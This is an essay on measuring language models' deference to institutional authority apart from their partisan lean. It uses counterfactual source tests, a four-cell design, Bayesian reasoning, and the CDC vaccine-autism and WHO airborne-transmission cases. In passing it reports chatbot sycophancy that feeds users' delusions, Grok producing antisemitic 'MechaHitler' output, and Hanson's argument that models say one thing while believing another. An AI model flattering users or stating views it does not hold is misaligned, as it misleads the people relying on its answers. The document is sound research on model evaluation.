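# Measuring language models' deference to institutional authority separately from their partisan lean

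## Institutional deference, partisan lean and why they are confused

Institutional deference is the extent to which a language model accepts a claim because an institution holds it, beyond what the claim's content and other evidence would produce. The institution may be a public agency, an expert body or an established newspaper. Partisan lean is a systematic tilt toward the positions of one party or one side of the left-right divide. Peng, Yang and colleagues objected in *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) that much of the research on language models' politics places models on a single line from left to right. On that line, a model that only repeats the positions of official bodies can appear partisan.

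Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism, and it answers that studies have found no link. Until November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, gave the same answer. The chatbot might give it for at least three reasons. Its training may have tilted it toward the Democrats, whose supporters accept this answer more often than Republicans do. It may have learned the answer from the research itself. Or it may be deferring to the CDC. These reasons can work together, and nobody can tell from the answer alone which of them produced it.

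### The counterfactual

What singles out deference to the CDC is a counterfactual question: would the answer change if the institution had said otherwise and everything else had stayed the same? As a difference, that is

deference = (agreement with the claim when the institution affirms it) − (agreement when the institution denies it).

A model defers to the CDC on this point if it would stop denying the link after the CDC reversed itself. Earlier agreement with the CDC is not enough. The definition does not settle whether the model should switch, which depends on how reliable the institution is.

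Experimenters measure the counterfactual through the source effect, the change in a model's answer when they change only the named source of a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) show a model two tables that disagree about a detail of a fictional person or building, and record the probability of each answer. Then they attach a source to each table and record the probabilities again. They measure the shift, P(answer A with sources named) − P(answer A with no sources named). Because the people and buildings are fictional, the model can't answer from prior knowledge of them. The newspapers and agencies are fictional too, so the political reputations of real ones don't affect the result.

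A prompt experiment tests only part of the counterfactual, though. If the CDC had said otherwise for twenty years, the newspaper articles and forum arguments the model learned from would have been different too. A model could ignore every source label in a prompt and still repeat a claim it learned only because an institution had spread it. Testing for that would require retraining the model on altered text.

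Several other tendencies can produce the same behavior as deference. Plain agreement is the easiest to rule out in principle. A model and an agency can both state that measles is contagious because it is, and the model would keep stating it if the agency stopped. Partisan lean is harder to rule out. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's ideology as a pattern in the positions it expresses and makes no claim about beliefs inside the model. It avoids the word "bias" because that implies a distance from neutrality, and nobody has a good definition of political neutrality. The paper compares 43 models with US legislators, judges and voters, and finds that a moderate overall score is usually the net result of strongly partisan positions on different topics, some liberal and some conservative. So partisanship can still affect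 a given answer even when a model's average lean is near zero.

User sycophancy means shifting an answer toward what the person asking appears to believe or want. A test for it keeps the institution's statement fixed and varies what the user appears to believe or want. Sycophancy is easily confused with institutional deference when a user writes that the CDC is right about something and asks the chatbot to confirm it, because a reply that agrees could be following either the agency or the user.

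A preference for the status quo looks like deference while institutions defend existing arrangements, but the two lead to different answers when an institution changes them. According to KFF, a health policy research organization, changes the CDC announced in January 2026, together with others since October 2025, cut the number of diseases targeted by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. A deferential model that learned of the change would move toward the shorter schedule, while a model that favored the status quo would stay with the longer one.

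### When an agency and most specialists disagree

Official positions also need to be distinguished from expert consensus. An official position is what a government body or other institution with formal authority currently states. Expert consensus is what most qualified specialists believe. Majority opinion is what most people in some population think, and it can differ from both. The official and expert views on vaccines diverged in late 2025, after decades of agreement. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has pointed out that they had agreed because the CDC and the medical associations relied on the same body of research.

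The first key point on the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page used to be that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism spectrum disorder. The agency replaced that point on November 19, 2025, as Fitch reported in *CDC Updates Website Page to Implicate Vaccines in Autism* (2025). The new first point is that flatly denying a causal link is "not an evidence-based claim" because studies "have not ruled out" a role for infant vaccines. The second is that health authorities have ignored studies that support a link. The change came under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who oversees the CDC. The American Medical Association responded that decades of studies show no link, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America called the change political. The president of the American Academy of Pediatrics asked the CDC to take down the false information.

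Strictly, the old and new sentences do not contradict each other. No set of studies can rule out a very small effect, so a reader could accept that a link has not been ruled out and still hold that the evidence is heavily against one. A yes-or-no score on these sentences therefore cannot show whether a model that accepts the new one is deferring to the agency or only making a pedantic point about proof.

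The official position is also not fully consistent. The agency kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but added an asterisk. According to the footnote, the heading stayed because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee. Farther down in the new text, the agency concedes that reviews of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine found no association with autism and rated the strength of that evidence as high. Other CDC pages still reported no association at the time, according to Fitch.

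In July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote about the Senate with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism, according to NOTUS's *Senate Committee Advances Trump's CDC Picks After Bill Cassidy Relents*. CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee* called this a "minor update". The revised page still cited a 2010 study of the hepatitis B vaccine that its publisher had retracted in May, according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. In early September 2026 the two disputed key points were still on the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page. President Trump had ordered a reduction in childhood vaccine recommendations on August 10, although Kennedy's own research program had yet to produce evidence of a link between vaccines and autism, as Seitz and Armour reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits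 Stalls* (2026).

Majority opinion stayed closer to the specialists' view. Days after the change, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,006 US adults which of the two sentences was closer to their own view, without telling them which was current. Of the respondents, 52% chose the old sentence, 30% chose the new one, and the rest were unsure. Only 20% could identify the sentence then on the CDC's site, so few of them can have been following the agency's latest position. Asked whose advice they would take if the CDC and the AMA disagreed about a vaccine's safety, 35% chose the AMA and 16% chose the CDC. Democrats and Republicans both preferred the AMA.

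### How training could produce deference

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages, and either could make it deferential. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. The same official claim often appears many times in that text, such as on an agency's page, in a news story that quotes the page, and in an encyclopedia article that cites both. This repetition alone can teach the model the claim. The model may also learn, more generally, that text which opens with "according to the national statistics office" tends to continue as though the figure were right. For better or worse, this second lesson matters more, because it would carry over to official claims that were not in the training text.

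In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the kind of answer they prefer. A rater who cannot judge a medical claim will probably check an official site or reward an answer that cites one. If enough raters do this, the model learns to give official answers.

Both stages could equally produce partisan lean, if the text or the raters tilt one way. Aldahoul and colleagues list training data and human-feedback training among the sources of any consistency in models' political positions. Both stages also teach models many true things. A description of a model's training therefore isn't enough to determine which of the three reasons explains an answer.

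Timing also affects the answer. If a model's training text ends before November 2025, it contains only the older CDC sentence, while a chatbot that searches the web will find the newer one. Even if both were equally inclined to defer, the model would deny the link and the chatbot would hedge.

### Why official answers score as partisan ones

Most political tests of models use surveys of people to define left and right. Agreeing with a statement counts as a point toward the left if Democrats endorse it much more often than Republicans do. If Democrats also trust the institution behind the statement more, a model that merely repeats the institution's position will score points toward the left even if it has no partisan lean.

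A second axis separates deference from partisan lean only if it measures deference. Peng and colleagues scored 43 models from 2023 and 2024 on partisan orientation, using topics such as abortion and immigration, and on what they call sociopolitical engagement. The engagement questions cover concern about climate change and discrimination, accuracy on misinformation, and which national problems matter most. A model that repeats official facts would do well on the accuracy questions, but so would a model that knows the facts for other reasons, and none of the questions vary what an institution has said.

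The party gap in trust varies by institution. Harvard researchers and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, asked 2,205 US adults in March and April 2026 whether they trusted the CDC's health recommendations. KFF asked in January about trust in the CDC for reliable vaccine information. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about confidence in journalists, and the polling firm SSRS asked about federal statistics. Gallup found that the party gap in confidence in institutions reached a new high in 2026, and Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026) reports Gallup's averages across 14 institutions.

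| What respondents trust | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC health recommendations | Spring 2025 | 92% | 63% | de Beaumont Foundation |
| CDC health recommendations | Spring 2026 | 34% | 67% | de Beaumont Foundation |
| CDC information on vaccines | January 2026 | 55% | 43% | KFF |
| Journalists | December 2025 | 61% | 25% | Pew Research Center |
| Federal statistics | 2026 | 50% | 53% | SSRS |
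| 14 institutions, average | 2026 | 23% | 36% | Axios |

In the two CDC rows from the de Beaumont Foundation, a 29-point Democratic lead in trust became a 33-point Republican lead within a year. Anyone who used agreement with the CDC as a rough sign of Democratic sympathies in early 2025 would have had to read it as a sign of Republican sympathies by 2026, even if no model had changed.

The size of the reversal is uncertain because polls give different results. In November 2025 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found no significant party difference in confidence that the CDC provides trustworthy information on vaccine safety. KFF then found Democrats more trusting by 12 points in January, and the de Beaumont Foundation found Republicans far more trusting in spring. The questions differed, and trust in an agency's recommendations in general is different from trust in what it publishes about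 vaccines. A poll about the claim itself is a better basis for coding an item as left or right than a poll about the institution.

### The four-cell design

The remedy is to vary the two things independently. Sort claims by whether they match the official position or run contrary to it, and separately by whether they are left-coded or right-coded, meaning more popular with that side. That gives four cells. Suppose a model agrees with the claims in each cell at these invented rates:

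| | Left-coded | Right-coded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Contrary | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Average | 65% | 45% | |

The deference effect is the difference between the row averages, 80 − 30 = 50 points. The partisan effect is the difference between the column averages, 65 − 45 = 20 points. This model leans left, but its responses depend far more on whether a claim is official.

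If a test contains only official left-coded claims (90% agreement) and contrary right-coded claims (20%), the gap is 70 points. That gap is the sum of 50 points of deference and 20 points of left lean, but a researcher who thinks only in terms of left and right will call all of it partisan. If the test contains only official right-coded claims (70%) and contrary left-coded claims (40%), the same model appears to lean right by 30 points, because its left lean is subtracted from its deference.

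The two CDC sentences illustrate both mistakes. Before November 19, 2025, "no link" was the official position and was left-coded, while "not ruled out" contradicted it and was right-coded. Since then, "not ruled out" has been the official position and "no link" has contradicted it. If the model in the table learned of the edit and kept the same response rates, its score on a two-sentence test would move from 70 points left to 30 points right.

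If the official claims in a test are also the better-supported ones, the 50 points overstate the deference effect because some of them come from the evidence. The CDC case avoids this problem by using the same sentences before and after the edit. Call the deference effect d, the partisan effect p and the effect of the evidence e. The evidence favored "no link" both times, so the model's preference for that sentence is p + e + d before the edit and p + e − d after it. Half the difference between the two results is d, here (70 + 30) / 2 = 50. Half their sum is p + e, here (70 − 30) / 2 = 20. The edit therefore isolates deference but doesn't separate partisan lean from the effect of the evidence. To separate those, a test also needs claims where the evidence favors the right-coded side or is about even.

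The averages can also hide a more troubling pattern, in which a model defers to institutions only when their claims lean one way. A model that agrees with 90% of official left-coded claims and 40% of all other claims shows 50 points of deference on left-coded claims and none on right-coded ones. Yet its deference and its partisan lean both average 25 points, which looks like a mild mixture of the two. Statisticians call this pattern an interaction, and a test can detect it only if all four cells contain claims.

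Real claims exist for every cell. These are candidates for the United States, with the share of each party that endorses them:

| Cell | Candidate claim | Democrats | Republicans | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, left-coded | Studies show no link between vaccines and autism (CDC, before November 19, 2025) | 74% | 33% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Official, left-coded | Children should have to be vaccinated to attend school (most state laws) | 91% | 65% | de Beaumont Foundation |
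| Official, right-coded | Studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism (CDC, since then) | 14% | 48% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Official, right-coded | People should consume more beef and whole milk (federal dietary advice, 2026) | 44% | 80% | de Beaumont Foundation |
| Contrary, left-coded | The childhood vaccine schedule should not shrink (against federal policy, 2026) | about 82% | about 35% | de Beaumont Foundation |
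| Contrary, right-coded | Parents should be free to send unvaccinated children to school (against most state laws) | about 9% | about 35% | de Beaumont Foundation |

The figures marked "about" are what remains after subtracting the share who took the opposite view. The list has too many vaccine items to serve as a finished test. It also mixes factual claims with claims about what people should do, on which an agency's expertise may count for less. The items need not all come from health agencies. Statements by the police or the armed forces are worth trying in the official right-coded cell, because Gallup listed both among the institutions in which Republican confidence rose most in 2025.

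A claim's institutional and partisan labels hold only for one country at one time. KFF describes the shortened US vaccine schedule as an outlier among peer nations, so a claim that matches official guidance in the United States may contradict it in Britain or Germany, where vaccination may also divide the parties differently. Within the United States, the labels can shift with an election. Gallup attributes part of the party gap in confidence in institutions to the presidency, where the gap varies widely with the president's party. Brian Castrucci, who heads the de Beaumont Foundation, told PBS News that it remains to be seen whether Republican support for the health agencies will fall under another Democratic president. Every test item therefore needs a date, which has to be the model's training cutoff if it answers from memory or the day of the test if it searches the web.

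## When a model is right to defer

How far a model should move when an agency takes a position depends on how much the agency's statement reveals about the truth. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the amount. Let H be a claim and A the event that an agency asserts it. Then

P(H | A) = P(A | H) P(H) / [P(A | H) P(H) + P(A | not H) P(not H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability the model should assign to the claim given all its other evidence. P(A | H) is the probability that the agency would assert the claim if it were true, and P(A | not H) is the probability that it would assert the claim if it were false.

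Suppose the prior probability that a claim is true is 0.30, and the agency asserts such claims 90% of the time when they are true and 20% of the time when they are false. In Bayes' rule, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the denominator is 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. The agency's assertion therefore raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.30 to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

Odds make the calculation easier when more than one agency asserts the claim. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, here 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Each assertion multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, P(A | H) / P(A | not H), here 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. One agency raises the odds to 1.93, a probability of 0.66, as before. A second agency with the same error rates, working independently, raises them to 8.68, a probability of about 0.90.

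But suppose the second agency copies whatever the first one publishes. Once the first has asserted the claim, the second will assert it whether or not the claim is true, so the second assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 0.66. Likewise, a single agency that would assert the claim either way provides no evidence for it. Its statement may well be true, but the probability stays at 0.30.

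| What the model learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 0.30 |
| One agency asserts it | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| A second, independent agency agrees | 4.5 × 4.5 | 0.90 |
| A second agency agrees, but copies half the time | 4.5 × 1.58 | 0.75 |
| A second agency agrees, but always copies | 4.5 × 1 | 0.66 |
| The only agency would assert it either way | 1 | 0.30 |
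| The one agency denies it | 0.125 | 0.05 |

The half-copying agency asserts the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if it is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 if it is false, which gives the ratio of 1.58. The last row assumes that the agency always either asserts or denies the claim, so it denies 10% of true claims and 80% of false ones.

The table also gives a target for deference, which is the gap between a model's agreement with a claim when an agency affirms it and when the agency denies it. If agreement means the probability the model gives the claim, the target is 0.66 − 0.05 = 0.61 for the first agency and zero for the agency that would assert the claim whether or not it was true.

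A model should change its estimate less in response to an agency's statement when the other evidence is strong. With a prior of 0.01, an assertion by the same agency raises the probability only to about 0.04, and a denial lowers it to about 0.001. A model with good independent evidence that vaccines do not cause autism should therefore have changed its estimate very little when the CDC changed its page, even if it considered the agency as reliable as before.

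### Estimating an institution's reliability

Nobody knows these error rates for a real agency, so a model has to estimate them from indirect signs, as people do. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two experts on a subject the novice cannot judge: the arguments each gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

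Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because only a specialist can check many of the premises. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though an inconclusive one, since a well-coached witness can also sound well informed.

On agreement, Goldman proves the copying result above in a more general form. If expert X already believes H, then Y's agreement adds something only if

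P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Y's agreement adds nothing if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, even if Y agrees only 40% of the time. Y can pass this test by running a separate experiment, or by going through X's reasoning and being prepared to reject it. Counting how many people hold a view therefore settles little on its own. Goldman says he would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than the scientists do.

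Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it needs an illegitimate assumption. A copier seems to add evidence in at least one kind of case. If a health ministry adopts a foreign agency's guidance only after checking that agency's record, its decision to copy is evidence that the record is good. A model that learned of the decision should raise its estimate of the foreign agency's reliability, even though the ministry did no research of its own on the claim.

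Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Claims can become easy to check with time, so a novice can use them to assess an expert even if he couldn't judge them when they were made. Few people in 2001 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A language model is well placed to use this evidence because its training text often includes both an agency's early statement and a record of what happened afterwards. It could in principle compare a statistical office's first estimates with the later revisions, or a regulator's assurances with the recalls that followed.

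*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up the problem because a novice who tries to pick a side in a dispute between experts will not reliably reach a better justified judgment. This objection has less force for a language model, which usually has more knowledge than a novice. Goldman distinguishes the primary questions of a field, such as whether a drug works, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what prominent researchers make of it. He allows that someone with extensive knowledge of only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. A model trained on the medical literature fits that description fairly well, which makes it harder to say what it should do with its own view once an agency has taken a position.

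### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes her definition of a preemptive reason as one "that replaces other reasons the subject has". The person is still aware of the other reasons but sets them aside. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the law against being late. On Zagzebski's view, people may defer when they conscientiously judge that believing the authority is more likely to get them to the truth than working the matter out themselves. They may also defer if the resulting beliefs are more likely to survive their own careful reflection.

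The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, and you give its verdicts extra weight but still sometimes overrule it. Your error rate matches the authority's where you agree with it, but stays at your own, higher rate where you overrule it. So you can only do as well as the authority by following it every time.

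Zagzebski supports this with an experiment on guessing which light will flash next. If the green light flashes 75% of the time, rats learn to always pick green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to pick green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

Lackey accepts that second-guessing an authority can lead to more errors but denies that preemption follows. A person could treat the authority's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs everything else, and would score exactly as well as the rats without setting any reasons aside. Some policies are also better than always following the authority, for example following it except when one knows that it is wrong.

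Suppose an agency is right on 90 of 100 questions and a model, working alone, is right on 70. On ten of the questions the model has decisive evidence and gets all ten right, while the agency gets six. If the model always defers, it scores 90. If it defers except on those ten, it scores 94. But suppose the model is bad at telling when its evidence is decisive, and instead overrules the agency on ten questions where the agency gets nine right and the model gets five. Then it scores 86, and would have done better to follow Raz by always deferring. So for models, much of the dispute depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

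Lackey also objects that preemption seems to make it rational to believe a trusted pastor who says that women are morally inferior to men, because the listener sets aside all the evidence against the claim. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous statement, such as a doctor's prescription for 4,000 pills an hour, can defeat the belief that its source is an authority. Lackey answers that a statement seems outrageous only in light of the background evidence that the listener is supposed to have set aside. She also objects that preemption gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other. If a model treats both the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics as authorities on vaccines and they disagree, it cannot choose between them without weighing some evidence.

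Her alternative is to regard experts as advisors, whose testimony is one piece of evidence to weigh along with the rest, as a jury does with expert witnesses. Philosophers call this the total-evidence view. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists Christoph Jäger as one of its defenders and as one of the critics who object that preemption detaches people from the grounds they had for their beliefs. Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority also requires more than superior knowledge. The authority must be able and prepared to help the person reach that person's own goals, such as knowing the truth, so an agency that knows the truth but isn't prepared to help in this way would not qualify.

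### When the model already has the evidence

Raz's argument assumes that "there is no other relevant information available". That assumption fits a patient who has no medical training, but not a model whose training text includes the clinical trials. On the total-evidence view, such a model should combine the trial results with what the agency concluded from them, without counting the same evidence twice.

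If E stands for the studies the model already has, the relevant likelihood ratio is P(A | H, E) / P(A | not H, E). This is the probability that the agency would make its statement given those studies if the claim were true, divided by the probability if the claim were false. If the agency simply summarizes E, it would publish the same summary in either case, so the ratio is 1. This is Goldman's copying result with the studies in place of the first expert. The agency's statement is still evidence if the agency has unpublished data. It is also evidence if the model may have misread the studies and the agency's specialists probably read them correctly, so a model with weak statistical judgment has good reason to defer more than a strong one.

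Lackey quotes the philosopher Paulina Sliwa on a point that supports Zagzebski's side. When people worry that their moral judgment is biased, further deliberation may be biased too, and may let them rationalize good advice away. This matters a great deal for partisan lean, because a model whose training has tilted it toward one party is in a similar position. If it weighs each official claim on the merits, the tilt can affect the weighing, and it may defer only when the claim suits its side. A rule of always deferring to the agency would prevent this, but it would also subject the model to the agency's errors and any political pressure on the agency.

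Lackey describes an oncologist who learns from a competent colleague that a patient has pancreatic cancer, but is told none of the details. The oncologist knows the diagnosis is right, but Lackey argues that she should not announce it as an expert, because she could not answer the patient's questions. Any chatbot that gives a parent the official position on vaccines but cannot explain the studies behind it has the same problem, even when the position is correct.

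Lange writes about people who defer to AI systems, but his rule carries over to a model that defers to institutions. He would have the user defer to a reliable authority by default and withhold or revisit that deference in four circumstances:

- the claim falls outside the domain where the authority has shown itself reliable
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees
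- the user has independent reasons that the authority plausibly did not consider

At least one of these applied to the CDC's new statement on autism from the day it appeared, because the main medical associations contradicted it. The rule only covers when to look again, so the likelihood ratio is still needed to work out how much to change a belief.

### How institutions go wrong

Most complaints about institutions amount to claims about one of the terms in the formula. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, points out that people often, perhaps mostly, have to rely on experts who may be biased or whose interests may differ from their own. If an agency would gain from people accepting a claim, or if an industry has captured the agency, the agency is more likely to assert the claim when it is false, and the likelihood ratio falls toward 1.

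Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published studies of new cancer drugs by funding source in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Unfavorable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Suppose, generously, that the nonprofit studies were all correct and that both groups tested equally good drugs. Then 62% of the drugs deserved a conclusion that was not unfavorable, but 95% of the industry studies gave one. Learning that an industry study had not criticized a drug could therefore raise the probability that the drug was acceptable from 0.62 to at most 0.62 / 0.95, or about 0.65. The companies may have tested better drugs, in which case the bias was smaller.

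By the same logic, statements against an institution's interests deserve extra weight. A manufacturer's unfavorable report on its own drug is strong evidence. The CDC's new text on autism concedes that reviews found no link to the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. That concession is also strong evidence, because an agency intent on raising doubts about vaccines would probably have left it out if it could.

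Correlated errors are harder to detect because they look like consensus. Goldman notes that people in the same field commonly take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same few experts, and that a bias can run through a whole discipline. Even a small chance of this limits how much agreement can prove. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agencies with error rates of 10% and 20% all rely on one faulty method that would make them all assert the claim. If four agencies agree, the probability that the claim is true is about 0.85, compared with more than 0.99 if their errors were certain to be independent. If ten agree, the probability drops to about 0.77. Ten independent agencies that each miss 10% of true claims would all assert a true claim only about a third of the time, so unanimity begins to suggest a common source.

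These calculations also apply to a model's training text, where a thousand pages that repeat an official figure may amount to one piece of evidence. The CDC and the medical associations used to agree, but they relied on shared research, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between bodies that had each run their own studies. It was still some evidence, since either could have caught a mistake in the other's reading of that research.

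Institutions also make statements to change what people do. In December 2020 Anthony Fauci, then the US government's best-known infectious disease official, told Donald McNeil of the *New York Times* that he had raised his estimate of the herd immunity threshold, the share of people who had to be immune before the epidemic would die down. He said he did this partly because polls showed that more Americans were willing to take a vaccine. His numbers were within the range scientists considered plausible, but a listener who knew how he chose them would have learned less from them about the virus.

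Grundmann argues in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them* that scientific facts do not imply any particular course of action, and that scientists have no special authority on what people should do. An agency's recommendation combines a view of the facts with a judgment about trade-offs and values. A model can have good reason to accept the agency's view of the facts but much weaker reason to adopt its judgment about what is worth doing.

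### The WHO and airborne transmission

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets that infected people produce when they cough, sneeze or speak. A WHO scientific brief from the same week cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that reported no airborne transmission.

The evidence was already less one-sided than the post suggested. Earlier that month, 61 members of a choir in Washington State had rehearsed while one of them had symptoms, and 52 of the others fell ill. In July 2020 the aerosol researchers Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, an appeal that 239 scientists supported. Three days later the WHO acknowledged that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded and poorly ventilated rooms.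 At the end of April 2021 it said in its public guidance that people could catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, which are particles small enough to hang in the air, but it did not use the word "airborne" there until December 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's departing chief scientist, told *Science* in November 2022 that she regretted the organization had not called the virus airborne much earlier.

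Part of the dispute was about the word "airborne," which in infection control traditionally meant spread over long distances by very fine particles, as with measles. The label also calls for respirators and special isolation rooms, and respirators were scarce in early 2020. An organization in that position has reasons to demand a lot of proof before it uses the word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an organization would deny airborne spread 70% of the time when it was real and 95% of the time when it was not. Its denial should lower a probability of 0.30 only to about 0.24. A denial from the agency in the table, which makes far fewer false denials, would have lowered it to 0.05. A model that treated the WHO's "FACT" as equally reliable to that agency's denial would have become much too confident, even though some deference was reasonable.

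A model's answer to a question set in March 2020 should be scored by what the evidence supported at the time, not by whether it matches what the WHO said later. For instance, the absence of reports of airborne spread from China was weak evidence against it unless investigators there had been looking for it. By July, the case for revisiting deference was strong on two of Lange's grounds, because qualified scientists disagreed with the WHO and gave reasons that its guidance had not adequately addressed.

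Deferring to expert consensus instead of the official position would not have settled the matter either. Many infection-control specialists sided with the WHO, while researchers who studied how particles move through air tended to disagree with it. The question involved both medicine and physics, so a model would first have had to decide which experts to rely on.

### Should models move people toward expert opinion?

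The philosopher Dan Williams thinks that models' tendency to favor expert views is, on the whole, good for the public. In his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 3, 2026), he argues that social media was a democratizing technology that shifted influence from experts and other gatekeepers to the beliefs and biases of ordinary people, and that language models shift it back. He calls this effect "technocratising", a term that *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, credits him with coining. He builds on Matthews's *Pro-social media*, which makes a qualified case that models bring people's views of reality closer together.

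Williams gives an economic reason to expect this to last. Roper, in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes his argument that companies hoping to profit from selling expert-level intelligence have little to gain from partisan or false answers, which also expose them to legal and reputational risk. Williams adds that models may persuade people better than human experts because they can respond to a person's particular doubts about vaccines for as long as the person likes, politely and without the condescension many people hear in experts.

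Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* (2025), by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, traces models' mainstream answers mainly to pretraining and preference training. A search engine lets users scroll until they find a page they like, while a chatbot gives a single best answer. Hausfather hopes this will put expertise back at the center of public debate. But he cautions that a model's "consensus" is whatever the data and training make most likely, not a vote of experts, so it can depart from expert opinion where the training text does.

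According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and rests it mostly on his own use of models. Hvylya reports elsewhere that he claims only an effect "at the margin".

His critics raise several difficulties. Roper objects that the few companies that own the models have no interest in challenging the powerful, and that models absorb the prejudices of social media from their training data. *AI ↔ Social Media?* points to reports of "AI psychosis", in which chatbots appear to feed a person's delusions. In those cases, sycophancy toward the user would override any tendency to defer to experts. Hausfather worries that models will fragment, with people choosing ones that share their views. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to weaken experts' position. He recalls Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a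 COVID-19 treatment and answered his critics by citing his credentials. A layperson who can ask a model about the studies has less need to accept that answer.

Page and Williams could both be right, if models weaken the authority of individual experts while spreading what most experts believe. Whether that is an improvement depends on what people would otherwise have relied on. For someone whose alternative is a feed of viral videos, expert opinion with a likelihood ratio of 4.5 is a large gain. But everyone's errors become correlated. A chatbot that followed the WHO in April 2020 would have given the same mistaken answer to everyone who asked, leaving fewer people to notice the mistake. American television news had a similar weakness in the 1960s, when three networks relied heavily on official sources and passed on false government claims about the Vietnam War. Hvylya reports that Williams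 describes expert opinion as "often biased and wrong" and concedes that models might reduce the diversity of views.

The economist Robin Hanson is more worried about what conformity does to the models. He compares them to Winston in Orwell's *1984*, whom the state pressures until he sincerely believes that 2 + 2 = 5. In societies with taboos, Hanson argues, most people stay sane by not thinking much about the forbidden topics or by keeping their real opinions to themselves. In his view, models can do neither. They have to give detailed opinions on nearly everything, they know many facts that count against elite views, and people expect them to be logical. Hanson also thinks it is harder for them than for humans to think one thing and say another. He concludes that they need a deep form of self-deception, which may be unhealthy for them.

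One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that his argument assumes elite views are incoherent and conflict with strong evidence. Where the experts are right, a model can agree with them without contradicting itself or the evidence. Another reader asked for an example of a required belief as illogical as 2 + 2 = 5, which the post does not give. A third thought the pressure was modest and declining, since early models were quite deferential to mainstream medicine and recent ones are more open to alternatives. This reader also expected companies to hold back, because making a model dumber on one topic seems to make it dumber on others.

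Hausfather describes an example of this last point, though in this case the model was pushed away from elite opinion. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI told its model Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. Grok soon began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making insinuations about Jewish people. The narrow instruction had affected much more than the answers it was meant to change.

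Another of Hanson's readers argued that the distortion affects only what a model says and leaves its internal picture of the world intact. This disagreement can be tested. If Hanson is right, a model under pressure to endorse a false official claim should also make mistakes on related questions, such as what a particular study found or what would follow if the claim were true. If the reader is right, the model should answer those questions correctly and then endorse the official claim even though it contradicts those answers.

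## Questionnaires with fixed political axes

Researchers usually measure a model's politics with a questionnaire written for people. If one of these already measured deference to institutions, they could reuse it and the answers earlier studies collected. Several look promising because they have an axis labeled "authority" or "authoritarian".

### How the scoring works

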